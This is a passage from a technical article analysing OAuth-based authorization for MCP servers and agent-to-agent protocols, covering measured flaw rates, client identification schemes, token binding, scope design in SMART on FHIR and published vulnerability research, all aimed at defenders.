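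They then connected to the 119 servers using VS Code's Copilot as the client, recorded the traffic and sent altered requests to see which ones each server would refuse. They used their own accounts and stopped before reaching anyone's real data. Their tool raised 379 alerts, of which they confirmed 325 by hand. All 119 servers had at least one flaw, with an average of 2.7 per server.

| Category of flaw | Missing check | Servers affected |
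|---|---|---|
| Dynamic client registration | Limits on who may register and where codes may go | 115 (96.6%) |
| Open client environments | Enforcement of PKCE, or a consent page that shows where the code will go | 102 (85.7%) |
| Common OAuth mistakes | Exact matching of redirect addresses, unpredictable state values, codes that work only once | 34 (28.6%) |
| Delegated authorization | Protection of the second OAuth exchange, between the MCP server and the service behind it | 18 (15.1%) |

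Three flaws account for most of the total. The registration endpoints of 114 servers let an anonymous caller register any redirect address. The authorization servers for 81 let clients omit PKCE or use a weak form of it, and 72 servers did not show the user the redirect address. The paper's counts for its nine flaw types add up to 335 instead of 325, but these three flaws make up most of either total.

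The most common flaw almost follows from the definition of open registration. A client that runs on the web needs a redirect address on the public internet, and an authorization server with no record of the client can't verify that the address is the right one. The figure of 114 therefore probably reflects the design of DCR as much as careless programming. PKCE does not help either, because the attacker controls the client that began the exchange. The weak PKCE on 81 servers is a clearer failure, because MCP requires PKCE and a server can enforce it by rejecting any request without it.

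The 119 tested servers make up 5% of the servers with OAuth and 1.5% of the live ones, and all of them support the registration method that produced the most flaws, so they don't represent all MCP servers. The 316 servers with strict access controls may well be better run. Even if every untested server were sound, though, 114 of the 731 distinct servers that advertised DCR, or about 16%, would still let strangers register any redirect address.

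"At least one flaw" can also mean anything from a missing line on a consent page to an account takeover. Nine of the findings received CVE identifiers, the public reference numbers for vulnerabilities, and seven of those concerned open registration. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study of ordinary OAuth providers, OAuch, in which 97 of 100 left at least one known threat unaddressed, and the PKCE downgrade worked against 43% of those that supported PKCE. The MCP servers look worse on PKCE, at 68%, but when flaws are so common among OAuth providers, it is less surprising that every MCP server has at least one.

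### A web address as an identity

With CIMD, the client's ID is the web address of a file on its maker's domain. The file contains the client's name, its redirect addresses and the same ID. When a user wants to connect, the authorization server fetches the file and checks that the ID inside exactly matches the file's web address and that the requested redirect address is listed. Only someone who controls that part of the domain can change the list.

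The client's maker publishes one file, which works at every authorization server that supports the method. In the example above, 50 files replace 100,000 registrations. An administrator sees one ID for each application and can allow or block it. However, the maker needs a website, which is a new requirement for a program that otherwise runs entirely on a desktop.

Parecki and Smith (2026) set out the general standard, which is still a draft, in *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document*. They warn that the name and logo in the file are only the client's claims, so a dishonest developer can publish a valid file that gives a famous product's name. They therefore recommend that the consent page also show the domain, which is nearly what André DeMarre suggested to the OAuth working group in 2011. This helps users who look at the domain and know what it should be.

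The identity company Descope writes in *What the July 2026 MCP Revision Means for Identity* that CIMD leaves each authorization server to decide which domains to accept. Parecki and Smith suggest several policies. A server could accept only domains on a list, give an extra warning to the first 100 users of any new client, or treat recently registered domains with suspicion. It could also hide names and logos until somebody has reviewed them.

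Zhou and colleagues sensibly recommend moving from DCR to CIMD, but the move alone would not remove the most common flaw they found. An authorization server that accepts every domain will still accept an unknown client with an unknown redirect address, though the client will now have a lasting identifier that users can see and administrators can block. With that identifier, a server that protects little of value can reasonably accept every domain. A server that handles payments or medical records should probably accept only clients it knows, and Parecki and Smith allow an operator to register a CIMD address in advance for this purpose.

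CIMD also gives authorization servers new duties. If a client's maker lets its domain expire, whoever buys the domain takes over the client's identity, so authorization servers need to notice when a file's redirect addresses or keys change and consider asking users to approve the client again. They also fetch files from addresses supplied by strangers, so they must refuse addresses inside their own networks and must not follow redirects to other locations. Parecki and Smith suggest reading no more than 5 kilobytes. Carleton and Parecki advise fetching the file only after the user has logged in, which makes it harder for strangers to trigger requests.

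### Programs on the user's own machine

CIMD works best for clients that run on the web. Such a client has redirect addresses on its own domain and can publish a public key and sign its token requests with the matching private key. A desktop client can't keep a private key secret if it ships the same key in every copy. Its redirect address is usually "localhost", which means the user's own computer and reaches whichever program is listening there.

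A fake program on that computer can therefore claim to be a well-known client. Carleton and Parecki explain that this is hard to detect because the authorization server fetches the genuine file and the user sees the genuine name, but nothing ties the program that receives the authorization code to the company that published the file. PKCE doesn't help, since the fake program began the exchange and holds the secret. DCR has the same weakness.

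Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the consent page to show the host in the redirect address and recommends an extra warning when a client uses only localhost. These measures might make users ask whether they started the connection, but can't help them tell the two programs apart, since both would show "localhost". Many servers don't even display the redirect address, judging by the 72 out of 119 that did not.

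The severity of this weakness depends on what else the fake program could do. The user has to run the program first, so the attack is harder to carry out than one that needs only a click on a link. The program may also be able to steal the genuine client's stored tokens if the operating system doesn't keep programs' files apart. But impersonation adds to the damage, because it could get the program into services the user had never connected to anything.

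The client's maker can partly remedy this by running a signing service. The user logs in to that service, which issues a short-lived signed statement that the authorization server can verify. Carleton and Parecki concede that an attacker could still relay requests to the genuine signing service. Phone operating systems can go further by attesting that an app is unmodified, through Apple's DeviceCheck or Google's Play Integrity. The August 2025 post left desktop attestation to future work, and the July 2026 rules make attestation optional.

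### Third parties that vouch for clients

Carleton and Parecki rejected client certificates for MCP because they thought it impractical, in an open ecosystem, for all parties to trust a common certificate authority. US health exchange does use such certificates. HL7 publishes a security guide based on UDAP (Unified Data Access Profiles), under which an app's maker obtains a certificate from an authority that members of the exchange trust. To register, the client sends its name, redirect addresses and other details in a statement signed with the certificate's private key. The authorization server verifies the signature, traces the certificate back to the trusted authority and checks that nobody has revoked it. The server can then register the client automatically, as with DCR, except that someone has already vetted the client's maker.

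Under UDAP, the health record server also signs its own metadata with a certificate, so the app can check whose server it has reached. MCP's core rules don't require this. An MCP client can use HTTPS to confirm that it has reached a particular domain, but the user then has to judge whether to trust the domain's owner, perhaps with help from a directory of servers.

OpenID Federation divides the vouching among several levels of organizations. A university, for example, publishes a signed description of itself and its keys. A national university network signs a statement about the university, and an international body signs one about the network. A service that trusts the international body can follow this chain down to a university it has never dealt with. Each level can also restrict what members below it may do.

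Both systems depend on members who accept a common authority and its rules. Hospitals and universities have reasons to do so, but a hobbyist's MCP server and a new desktop assistant may have no authority in common. An authority also vouches only for what it examined. A certificate can establish that a company exists and controls its key, but the company can still lie about why it wants a patient's records.

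Agent protocols could add vouching gradually. Parecki and Smith's draft allows a CIMD file to include a signed statement from a third party, which an authorization server can use or ignore. An industry body could then vouch for finance or health agents while other clients still connected without such a statement.

### When the employer decides

Companies already have an authority of this kind in their own login system, where administrators decide which applications each employee may use. MCP's enterprise-managed authorization extension, which the Model Context Protocol project declared stable in June 2026, uses that system to decide which MCP connections to allow. The steps, as Descope describes them, are:

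1. The employee signs in to the assistant through the company's login system.
2. When the assistant needs an MCP server, it asks the login system for access, without sending the employee to a consent page.
3. The login system applies the administrator's policy. If the policy allows the connection, it issues a signed statement about the employee.
4. The MCP server's authorization server verifies the statement and issues its own access token, with its own limits.

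The employee no longer has to approve each server, and the administrator can see and withdraw access in one place. In Anthropic's launch announcement, *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors*, a customer's IT engineer reports connecting 2,000 employees this way through the identity company Okta, with no extra steps for them. A testimonial from a product launch is little evidence of how often setup goes wrong. Okta (2026) names Asana, Atlassian, Figma and Supabase among the first services to take part.

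The login system, the client and the authorization server all have to support the extension, and the Model Context Protocol interest group for it exists partly to find combinations that don't work together. The login system also becomes a more valuable target, since anyone who controls it can connect to everything it covers. The client may present a SAML statement from the employee's login, so flaws in SAML verification matter here too.

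The Model Context Protocol (MCP) documentation says that withdrawing an employee's access takes effect immediately for all clients, which is true of new requests to the login system. But the MCP server's authorization server issues its own tokens. Short token lifetimes therefore still matter, because a token issued before the withdrawal would presumably keep working until it expired or that server cancelled it.

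Employer approval would have done the most to limit the Context.ai breach, in which someone at Vercel had connected a work account to an outside AI product. Enterprise-managed authorization provides this control only for participating MCP servers. An employee could still approve an ordinary OAuth request from an outside company unless the administrator also restricts which apps can connect to the company's Google or Microsoft accounts. A participating MCP server could leave a similar gap if it still accepted those employees' own consent, so its operator needs to turn that off for companies that want to decide centrally.

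## Tying tokens to the right user, client and server

An authorization server can accept the right client and still issue a token that ends up working for the wrong party. An ordinary access token is a bearer token, which means that it works for anyone who sends it. To make it less like cash, the programs involved have to tie the token, and the authorization code that comes before it, to particular parties:

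| Tied to | Failure if nobody checks | Usual mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| The authorization server that issued it | The client gives one server's code to another | `iss` parameter |
| The server meant to receive it | A server reuses the token somewhere else | `resource` parameter and an audience check |
| The program that holds it | A copied token works for a thief | Proof of possession |
| The user who consented | One person's account ends up under another person's login | A check of the user's session |

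### How a failed proof exposed mix-up attacks

OAuth initially assumed that a client knew its authorization server in advance, according to *OAuth 2.0 Security BCP* (2023), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards. A client that uses several authorization servers can confuse one with another, and for years a server's reply contained nothing reliable to show which server had sent it.

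Fett, Küsters and Schmitz (2016), in *A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OAuth 2.0*, came across this problem while trying to prove OAuth secure. They built a mathematical model of browsers, servers and attackers. An attacker in the model can store, combine and send anything it receives, but can't break encryption. One of the model's rules is

dec(enc(*x*, pub(*k*)), *k*) = *x*

so a message *x* encrypted with a public key opens with the matching private key *k*, and the model has no other way to open it. The researchers wanted to prove, among other things, that an attacker could reach a user's data through an honest client only by controlling the service that held the data, the user's browser, or a client that the user had trusted with a password.

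The attempted proof failed and revealed four attacks. In a mix-up attack, the user approves access at an honest authorization server, but the client treats the reply as coming from a server the attacker runs, so it sends the honest server's code to the attacker. Exact matching of redirect addresses doesn't help, because the code reached the right client. PKCE doesn't help much either, because the client sends its one-time secret along with the code. The client needed to check that the reply came from the server it had chosen.

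The other three attacks came from a redirect type that made the browser resend the user's password, from state values that leaked to other websites, and from clients that inferred which server had been chosen from the redirect address alone. Fett and colleagues confirmed the mix-up attack on two real implementations and reported all four attacks to the OAuth working group.

Their fix for mix-ups was to have each authorization server identify itself in its reply. The working group soon had a draft, but the finished standard did not appear until March 2022. RFC 9207, *OAuth 2.0 Authorization Server Issuer Identification* (Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett, 2022), names the new parameter `iss`, for issuer.

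Fett and colleagues completed the proof once all four fixes were in place. It covers careful implementations of the corrected protocol, in which, for example, every OAuth address uses HTTPS, clients choose a fresh state value for each login, and honest sites run no untrusted scripts. The model leaves out expiry, refresh tokens, revocation and scopes, so its clients always get all of the user's data. The theft from Heroku's database does not contradict the proof, whose guarantee covers a client's users only while nobody has broken into the client.

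### What MCP clients now check

One MCP client often connects to many servers, and each may use a different authorization server. The Model Context Protocol (2026) post on the July 2026 release candidate says this pattern makes mix-up attacks more common and describes the issuer check as a mitigation that takes little effort.

Under the Model Context Protocol authorization rules, the client records the issuer from the chosen server's validated metadata before it opens the browser. When the reply arrives, the client compares `iss` with that record, character by character, before it sends the code anywhere. If they differ, it must not even display the error message in the reply, since an attacker may have written it. A reply without `iss` is harder to deal with:

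| Chosen server's metadata promises `iss` | Reply contains `iss` | What the client does |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Compares it with the record |
| Yes | No | Rejects the reply |
| No | Yes | Compares it with the record |
| No | No | Continues |

The last row leaves a gap. In a mix-up, the client has recorded the attacker's server as the one it chose, and the attacker has no reason to promise `iss`. The client is then safe only if the honest server sends `iss` anyway, which MCP recommends but does not yet require. The maintainers expect to require it in a later version. Until then, operators of authorization servers can protect their own users by sending it.

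Clients could instead use a different redirect address for each authorization server. The Model Context Protocol proposal that introduced the check rejected this option because a CIMD file can't provide a separate address for every issuer, and the approach would be burdensome to run with DCR.

Agent platforms can confuse tools and customers as well as authorization servers. A platform may let outsiders contribute tools with their own OAuth settings, and it may hold connections for many customers. *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft, warns that an attacker's tool could then obtain an authorization code meant for an honest tool, possibly one that belongs to another customer. It calls for the platform to give each combination of tool, customer and OAuth provider its own identifier and to check that identifier when the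 reply arrives. The `iss` check can replace this only if the platform also looks up the server's addresses through its issuer. If a developer can enter those addresses separately, the issuer may be correct while the code goes to the wrong address.

### A signed statement for the wrong server

Some clients prove their identity to an authorization server with a short signed statement that names the client and an audience, the server that should accept the statement. In January 2025, the OpenID Foundation and the OAuth working group began disclosing a flaw in how clients choose that audience. The OpenID Foundation's *Notice of a Security Vulnerability* credits Tim Würtele, Pedram Hosseyni and Küsters, who co-wrote the 2016 proof.

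Several standards let clients use the authorization server's token address as the audience. But each server publishes its own token address, and nothing stopped a malicious server from publishing an honest server's address as its own. The client would then send the malicious server a signed statement that the honest server would accept, and the malicious server could use it to impersonate the client. The 2016 model could not have revealed this attack, because its clients had either a shared secret or no secret.

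According to Würtele and colleagues, the attack works only if the client uses the same key and client ID at both servers and authenticates somewhere other than the token address. A CIMD client has the same ID everywhere by design, and its file can list one public key for every server. MCP clients that sign their requests therefore have a particular reason to set the audience correctly.

The people who handled the disclosure first described the flaw on an unpublicised OpenID page. Three days later, on 27 January, they published a draft correction and the working group held a special call, according to the *OSW 2026 Progress Report on Handling an Actionable Security Vulnerability* (2026). They considered using the exact address that receives each statement as the audience, but this would give one server several identifiers and might fail if servers shared an address.

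The draft by Würtele and colleagues recommends the server's issuer identifier as the only audience. Most servers would not have to change, but some accept only their token address. A client using one of these should preferably have a separate key for each server. In July 2026, a year and a half after the disclosure, both this guidance and the correction to the signing standard were still drafts. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-27371*, an entry in a Spanish vulnerability database, rates the flaw 6.9 out of 10, or medium severity.

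### A valid signature on the wrong part

A SAML login can accept a false identity even when the signature is genuine and the signed statement names the right audience. The signature covers only one part of the XML document that the login system sends. In a signature wrapping attack, the document contains both the genuine signed statement and a false unsigned one. The code that verifies signatures checks the genuine statement and accepts it, but other code then reads the user's name from the false one.

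The cryptography works correctly here, but nothing checks that the program reads the same part that the signature covers. The safest design is for the verifier to pass only the signed part to the rest of the program.

The same kind of mismatch can occur without signatures. MCP's July 2026 revision requires clients to repeat the tool's name in a header, so that a gateway can route the request without reading its body. A gateway could then approve the tool named in the header while the server runs a different one named in the body, which would defeat the gateway's control. The revision therefore requires servers to reject requests in which the two names differ.

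### The right server and the right holder

Suppose an employee connects an assistant to a calendar server and a recipe server, and both accept tokens from the employer's authorization server. If the calendar server doesn't check a token's audience (the server it was issued for), whoever runs the recipe server can use the token sent there to read the employee's calendar.

MCP addresses this on both sides. The client must name the intended MCP server in the `resource` parameter, both when it requests consent and when it exchanges the authorization code for a token. The MCP server must reject any token that was not issued for it. The client's part has been mandatory since the June 2025 version, according to the identity company WorkOS (2026). Clients must send the parameter even to an authorization server that doesn't support it. Such a server may issue tokens that name no destination, and the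 MCP server should reject them.

An audience check doesn't stop a thief from copying a calendar token and using it at the calendar. Proof of possession is meant to prevent this. In one version, DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), the client creates a key pair and the authorization server ties the token to the public key. For each request, the client uses the private key to sign a short proof that includes the address it is calling and the time. Someone with only the token can't produce that proof. Mutual TLS achieves much the same with a certificate on the connection.

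DPoP could have made the tokens stolen from integration vendors useless if the vendors had kept the private keys elsewhere. A vendor that stores keys and tokens in one database will probably lose both if the database is breached. Keys in separate hardware are much harder to copy, although an intruder who controls the vendor's running software may still be able to use them. Würtele and colleagues point out that DPoP doesn't prevent audience injection, because the attacker obtains the token by posing as the client and can supply their own key. MCP's core rules use bearer tokens and don't require proof of possession.

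### The user who consented

An assistant on a phone may open consent pages in a browser where the user isn't logged in to the assistant. Some developers connect the browser to the assistant by putting a session identifier in the link. But one person can then start the connection and another can finish it, so the second person's calendar appears in the first person's account.

PKCE doesn't detect this, since the second person's browser completes the whole exchange and all the values match. Würtele and colleagues require the client to confirm, before it requests the token, that the same user started and finished the exchange. If the browser has no session to check, the client must send the user back to the app or ask them to log in again.

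A user's consent for one client can also end up covering another. Many MCP servers and integration vendors act as brokers that connect several clients to a service such as Google. If a broker has a single registration with Google, Google can't distinguish between the broker's clients. After a user approves access for one client, a malicious client may be able to connect through the same broker without the user seeing a consent page. The broker is then a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority for someone who lacks it.

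The broker can register each client separately with the service, or show its own consent page that names the client. Separate registration means more work for the clients' developers, while the broker's own page may require users to approve the same connection twice. For a broker with hundreds of services, showing its own consent page is probably the only practical choice.

### When one server calls another

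Suppose a user asks an assistant to plan a trip. The assistant calls a travel company's MCP server, which needs to see when the user is free. If the server forwarded the assistant's token to the calendar service, a service that followed MCP's rules would reject it, because the token was issued for the travel server.

The shortcut would work only if the calendar service stopped checking that tokens were issued for it. Every other server that the assistant had called could then use the token it received to access the calendar too. The calendar's operator would see requests that appeared to come from the assistant, with no sign that the travel company had sent them. The calendar service would also hold a token that worked at the travel server, where it could act as the user.

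Token exchange, which RFC 8693 defined in 2020, avoids this. The travel server sends the user's token to an authorization server that the calendar service trusts. It also identifies itself and asks for a token for the calendar. If policy allows the request, it receives a new one:

| Field | Assistant's token for the travel server | Travel server's token for the calendar |
|---|---|---|
| User (`sub`) | The user | The same user |
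| Destination (`aud`) | Travel server | Calendar service |
| Acting program (`act`) | None | Travel server |
| Permission (`scope`) | Plan trips | See free and busy times |

The calendar service can now identify the user whose data is requested and the program acting for that user. If the chain gets longer, the `act` field can also list the earlier programs, but of these programs, the service should consider only the current one when deciding whether to allow the request. The standard also permits exchanges that omit `act`, which makes the new token look as if the user were acting directly. Operators who want a record of the chain should not issue such tokens.

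Token exchange needs an authorization server that trusts the original token. This is easy to arrange within one company. A travel company and an unrelated calendar provider may not share such a server, in which case the travel server has to ask the user for a second consent. Most of the servers Zhou and colleagues tested worked this way. The travel server must then record which calendar token belongs to which user, and check the caller's identity each time it uses one.

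### Servers that don't ask who is calling

*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examined how often MCP servers fail to check who is sending a request. Some servers log in to a service once and use the same credential for every later request, whoever sends it, which the paper calls caller identity confusion. In one example, a server logs in to Slack with a powerful token when it starts, and anyone who can reach its tools can then read or post messages through it.

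The study collected the source code of 6,137 servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. A program traced the path from each tool call to any sensitive operation, such as running a command or reading a file, and looked for an authorization check along the way. Where the code was unclear, the program ran the server and called the tool to see whether the call succeeded.

Huang and colleagues classed 2,846 servers, or 46.4%, as insecure. Their detailed breakdown lists 2,554 secure ones, which makes 5,400 in total, so 737 servers seem to have no verdict. Without those, the insecure share is 53%. The breakdown also gives the types of failure:

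| Type of failure | Servers |
|---|---|
| No authorization check | 1,279 |
| One check, with the result saved for later calls | 242 |
| Checks while running that are partial or rely on shared memory | 1,639 |

These add up to 3,160 because some servers appear to have more than one type. Popular servers were often insecure too. Of the 86 with more than 1,000 GitHub stars, only 66 seem to have a verdict, and about 65% of those were insecure.

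The figures are based on the servers' code, and many of these servers may never have a second caller. A local server normally serves a single client. It becomes dangerous if someone puts it on a network without adding a login, and the study's threat model assumes that this has happened. The detector also missed 8% of authorization checks in Python code and 10% in other code, and a missed check can make a secure server look insecure. So the share of servers that strangers could misuse is probably well below half.

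In a separate review of 87 popular MCP projects, Huang and colleagues found eight with authentication flaws that could let an attacker run commands on the server. They attribute the flaws to how developers implement authorization, not to MCP itself. For remote servers, MCP's rules already provide the remedy by requiring a token with every request. The server has to identify the caller from that token each time and use only that caller's credentials.

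### Agents that delegate to other agents

The loss of identity can be worse when agents pass tasks to each other. Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) for passing these tasks in April 2025, and the Linux Foundation took over the project two months later. In *A2ABREAK*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) looked for flaws that remain even if every party follows the specification, including all its optional protections.

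The researchers used language models to turn the specification into 929 formal statements, and then into a map of 37 states and 76 transitions between them. The models searched this map for sequences of permitted messages that would break a security goal. Of the 17 candidates, 16 passed automated checks. The paper's first three authors reviewed these by hand and confirmed 11, rejected four and found one duplicate.

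That gives a precision of 11 out of 15, or 73.3%. The paper also reports an F1 score of 84.6%, which combines precision with the share of real flaws found. Together, the two figures imply that the method found every real flaw. Nobody knows how many flaws the specification contains, so the precision figure is more useful.

One confirmed flaw arises when agents pass tasks along a chain. A user gives a task to agent A, which passes it to agent B, which passes part of it to agent C. Each agent can identify only its direct caller. If C needs access to another service, its request goes back to the user with no reliable record of which agent made it or why. The request seems to the user to come from A, and B may be able to keep the credentials the user supplies.

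Lotfi and colleagues propose using OAuth token exchange to create a signed record of the chain, and issuing credentials that work only for the intended service and holder. In their formal model, this fix prevented a state in which the user's identity was lost. They did not measure how many deployed agents are exposed, but because the flaw is in the specification, each developer would have to add the missing protection separately. They reported the flaw to A2A's maintainers, who are working with them on a fix.

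### A new protocol or existing extensions

*SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that MCP needs its own security layer. The proposed Secure Model Context Protocol would give users, agents, tools and servers verified identities in a common registry. The two sides of each connection would authenticate each other. Every operation would carry a security context with details of identity, delegation and risk. The system would check this context against access policies and record it in an audit log.

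Tabata (2026) argues in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that issuer checks, credentials tied to one authorization server and long-running access are familiar problems in OAuth and OpenID Connect. He says organisations should apply established practice consistently and don't need a fundamentally new model.

The failures described above mostly support Tabata. OAuth already has extensions for the issuer, the audience, the holder and the chain of programs, and researchers have spent a decade finding faults in them. A new protocol would need the same scrutiny. SMCP's registry also needs an authority that everyone accepts, which is the same obstacle that client certificates face in MCP. Hou and colleagues support their design with worked examples and a list of the threats that each part addresses, which is weaker evidence than a formal proof or practical experience.

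But Tabata's approach works only if people use the extensions, and many are currently optional. Authorization servers need not send `iss`, clients need not prove possession, and two servers in a chain can each follow MCP without leaving a common record of the user's request. SMCP's idea of carrying the same context through every step would provide that record. MCP could probably get most of the benefit by defining a standard way to use token exchange between servers and requiring it wherever both servers trust the same authorization server.

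## Limiting what a connected agent may do

A token can identify the right user, client and server and still let an agent do far more than its task requires. Scopes are the main protection against this. HL7's experience with them is useful because it has already redesigned its scopes once to make them more fine-grained.

### From read and write to filtered records

HL7's *Scopes and Launch Context* describes version 1 of SMART on FHIR, in which a scope for clinical data had three parts: whose records the app could reach, the type of record, and whether the app could read, write or do both. The scope `patient/Observation.read` let an app read one patient's observations. But FHIR stores laboratory results, vital signs, social history and survey answers all as observations, and a version 1 scope could not grant access to one of these without the others.

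In a 2018 mailing-list discussion, *Scope support for profile granularity*, Steven Deng wrote that his organisation kept laboratory and imaging results in separate repositories, each with its own permissions for practitioners. Both repositories used the observation type, so a version 1 scope could not distinguish between them.

Version 2 splits reading and writing into five operations, each with its own letter: create, read, update, delete and search. It also lets a scope end with a filter. The table takes apart one scope from version 1 and two from version 2:

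| Part | `patient/Observation.write` | `patient/Observation.c` | `patient/Observation.rs?category=laboratory` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Whose records | One patient's | One patient's | One patient's |
| Type of record | Observations | Observations | Observations |
| Operations | Create, update and delete | Create | Read and search |
| Filter | None | None | Laboratory results |

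Under version 1 of SMART on FHIR, an app that added blood pressure readings needed `patient/Observation.write`, which could also let it delete old ones. Under version 2, it can request `patient/Observation.c`, which only allows it to create readings. A version 2 scope can also be limited with a filter, for example to laboratory results. In practice, the filter includes the full address of the code list that defines "laboratory", so two servers are less likely to interpret the word differently.

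Servers can still accept version 1 scopes by treating `read` as `rs` and `write` as `cud`. HL7's ballot draft of version 2 lets servers reject any scope string they don't recognise. A server that instead tried to interpret such a string letter by letter might take the `d` in `read` to mean "delete" and give a read-only app permission to remove records.

HL7's *SMART on FHIR Obligations and Capabilities*, part of its guide for the United States, requires certified record systems to support eight filtered scopes, three for conditions and five for observations. It only recommends a filter for clinical notes. Filters depend on how each record is labelled. An observation can have several categories, and a scope for any one of them gives access to it.

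Both versions let an app request access to everything with a wildcard. A patient who approves `patient/*.read` gives access to every type of record the server holds, including types it adds later. In HL7's example, a server that has only demographic details today might add genetic data in the future, and the old approval would cover it.

### One clinic, four scopes

Suppose a clinic has 2,000 patients with 400 records each. Each patient's records include 150 observations, 40 of which are laboratory results. A clinician who can open every patient's records connects an agent that needs one patient's laboratory results.

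| Scope | Records the agent can reach | Records it doesn't need |
|---|---|---|
| `user/*.rs` | 2,000 × 400 = 800,000 | 799,960 |
| `patient/*.rs` | 400 | 360 |
| `patient/Observation.rs` | 150 | 110 |
| `patient/Observation.rs?category=laboratory` | 40 | 0 |

Most of the reduction comes from replacing `user` with `patient`, which version 1 already allowed. Narrowing the type and adding the filter together remove only another 360 records. Those records may be important despite their small number, since the survey answers could include a depression questionnaire.

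Some tasks need records from many patients. If the agent had to watch for abnormal results across the whole clinic, `user/Observation.rs?category=laboratory` would give it access to 2,000 × 40 = 80,000 records, a tenth of what the wildcard allows.

Narrow scopes are longer, and an app that needs several categories must list them all. HL7's draft notes that some web servers limit request headers to about 8 kilobytes, which a token containing many scopes could exceed. It suggests that the token carry a short reference to the list of scopes instead of the list itself.

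### What the server has to check

The authorization server supplies the patient's identifier alongside the access token, since the scope `patient/Observation.rs` doesn't include it. When the agent asks for a particular observation, the FHIR server therefore has to check that the scope covers observations and then look up whose observation it is. If the scope is filtered by category, the server also has to check the observation's category.

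A server that checked only the scope would let the clinic's agent read the observations of all 2,000 patients, 300,000 records instead of 150.

Alissa Knight, a security researcher, found this kind of failure in several health data services. *Playing with FHIR* (Knight, 2021) reports her tests of five FHIR interfaces between March and September 2021. She found no flaws in the two that record vendors ran. Two data aggregators, which collect records from many providers, and one app developer ran the other three. Through those, she could reach more than 4 million patient and clinician records from her own patient login.

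Both aggregators let one patient's credentials retrieve other patients' data. One also kept separate healthcare providers' data together, so an app made for one provider could reach another provider's patients. A medication app let Knight change the doses in other people's prescriptions. The server behind another app sent every patient and clinician record it had and relied on the app to show Knight only her own.

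Knight also examined 15 mobile apps and found keys or tokens written into the code of eight, where anyone with a copy of the app could extract them.

According to SC Media, Knight had expected to find the flaws in the record platforms. Her results suggest that patients' data was at greater risk after it left those platforms, but five interfaces are a small sample. The record vendors also supported her research, and companies that agree to a test may be more confident in their security than others. The report's figures of 48 apps and 25,000 providers and insurers measure how widely the five interfaces were used, not how many organisations had a flaw.

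Critical Blue, which sponsored the research, sells Approov, a product that confirms requests come from a genuine app. Knight calls the paper client-sponsored content and recommends this kind of product. She reports that Approov blocked her test traffic, but it would not have fixed the central flaw, because a server that sends everyone's records to a genuine app still exposes them. She removed the names of all the affected companies, so outsiders can't check the findings or learn whether their own data was involved.

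In *Security Vulnerabilities in FHIR implementations* (Health Intersections, 2021), Grahame Grieve, who created FHIR, thanked Knight for useful work. He objected to press coverage that blamed every tested FHIR app and wanted more attention to the clean results for the record vendors. Two weeks later, HL7 (2021) issued an official statement that encouraged everyone to read the report and attributed the flaws to apps and aggregators. HL7 also noted that Knight had changed the paper's title to refer to FHIR "implementations" because people had misread the original.

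The HL7 Patient Empowerment Working Group invited Knight to two meetings and, in its *DRAFT proposed response to Playing with FHIR* (2021), asked for the vendor, version and flaws of each interface tested. In a later draft, *Statement on enhancing patient privacy and security* (2021), the group argued that the flaws should not become an excuse to block patients from their own data. It made five recommendations to US agencies, covering security testing, vulnerability reports, certification, clearer consent screens and enforcement of breach notification.

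HL7 was right that its standard had not caused the flaws, but that would be little help to a patient whose records leaked. An MCP server that collects health records for agents would be in much the same position as Knight's aggregators. It has to repeat the record system's checks, because the record system can't track what happens to the data once the server has it.

### Why excess permissions last

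Software often has permissions it never uses. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed, and a cloud security vendor's finding that accounts used only 1% of their permissions. This suggests that developers seldom remove a permission that causes no errors, though the figures don't show how much harm the extra permissions could do.

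Published scope lists make it easy to grant broader access than an operation needs. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines Google's tables for 517 programming interfaces, which list the scopes that authorise each operation. Any one of the listed scopes is enough, and Google leaves the choice to the developer. If the developer picks a broad scope, the software still works and no warning appears.

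It isn't always clear which scope is narrowest. Suppose one scope lets an agent read every calendar, and another lets it read and edit only the calendars it created. Neither is strictly narrower, because the first covers more calendars and the second allows more actions.

An agent's excess permissions can grow as it gains tools. *MCP-38* (2026), a list of threats to MCP systems, gives the example of an email summariser that can also send and delete messages. When an agent has several tools, someone who misleads it can use the combined permissions of all of them. Servers also tend to request new scopes when they add features and keep those scopes after the features are retired.

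### What consent clicks show

Consent screens are supposed to let users refuse excess access. HL7's *Best Practices* calls for a concise, plain-language summary of the scopes, and HL7's US guide requires servers to let users approve some scopes and refuse others. Apps should then handle receiving fewer scopes than they requested. The same guide warns that users often select every scope if the page has a "select all" option, though it gives no figures. It concludes that limits set before the user sees the page are essential.

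Agents show a similar pattern. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a vendor whose users approved 93% of the permission prompts from its coding agent. Many of those requests were probably reasonable, so the figure doesn't show that users would approve 93% of harmful ones. Approval is also weak evidence that users understood a request. But if they approved harmful requests at the same rate, the prompts would stop only 7% of them.

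The clinic could register its laboratory agent for laboratory results only. The consent page would then have to explain only that permission, and a user who clicked carelessly could grant nothing else. This would be safer than relying on users to notice one dangerous scope in a long list.

### Asking for more access during a task

An MCP token's scopes apply to one server, and the host may ask the user to approve individual tools. Neither limit necessarily controls what a tool does on a particular call. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) notes that approving a file tool might allow it both to list files and to delete them. According to the paper, MCP has no mechanism for limiting an approval to particular arguments or withdrawing it later.

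The Model Context Protocol lets a server determine the required scopes from a call's arguments. A file server could accept a read scope when the agent lists a folder and require a write scope when the same tool deletes one. But this is optional, and the server's developer has to build it. Separate tools for reading and deleting would be simpler, and users could more easily understand what they were approving.

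If an MCP server's first refusal doesn't name a scope, the client requests every scope in the server's `scopes_supported` list. In MCP, this list is meant to contain only the minimum scopes for basic use, but HL7 uses the same field name, in a different document, for the scopes an app may request. A developer who puts an MCP server in front of a FHIR system and copies the FHIR system's list into it could make agents request access to nearly everything by default.

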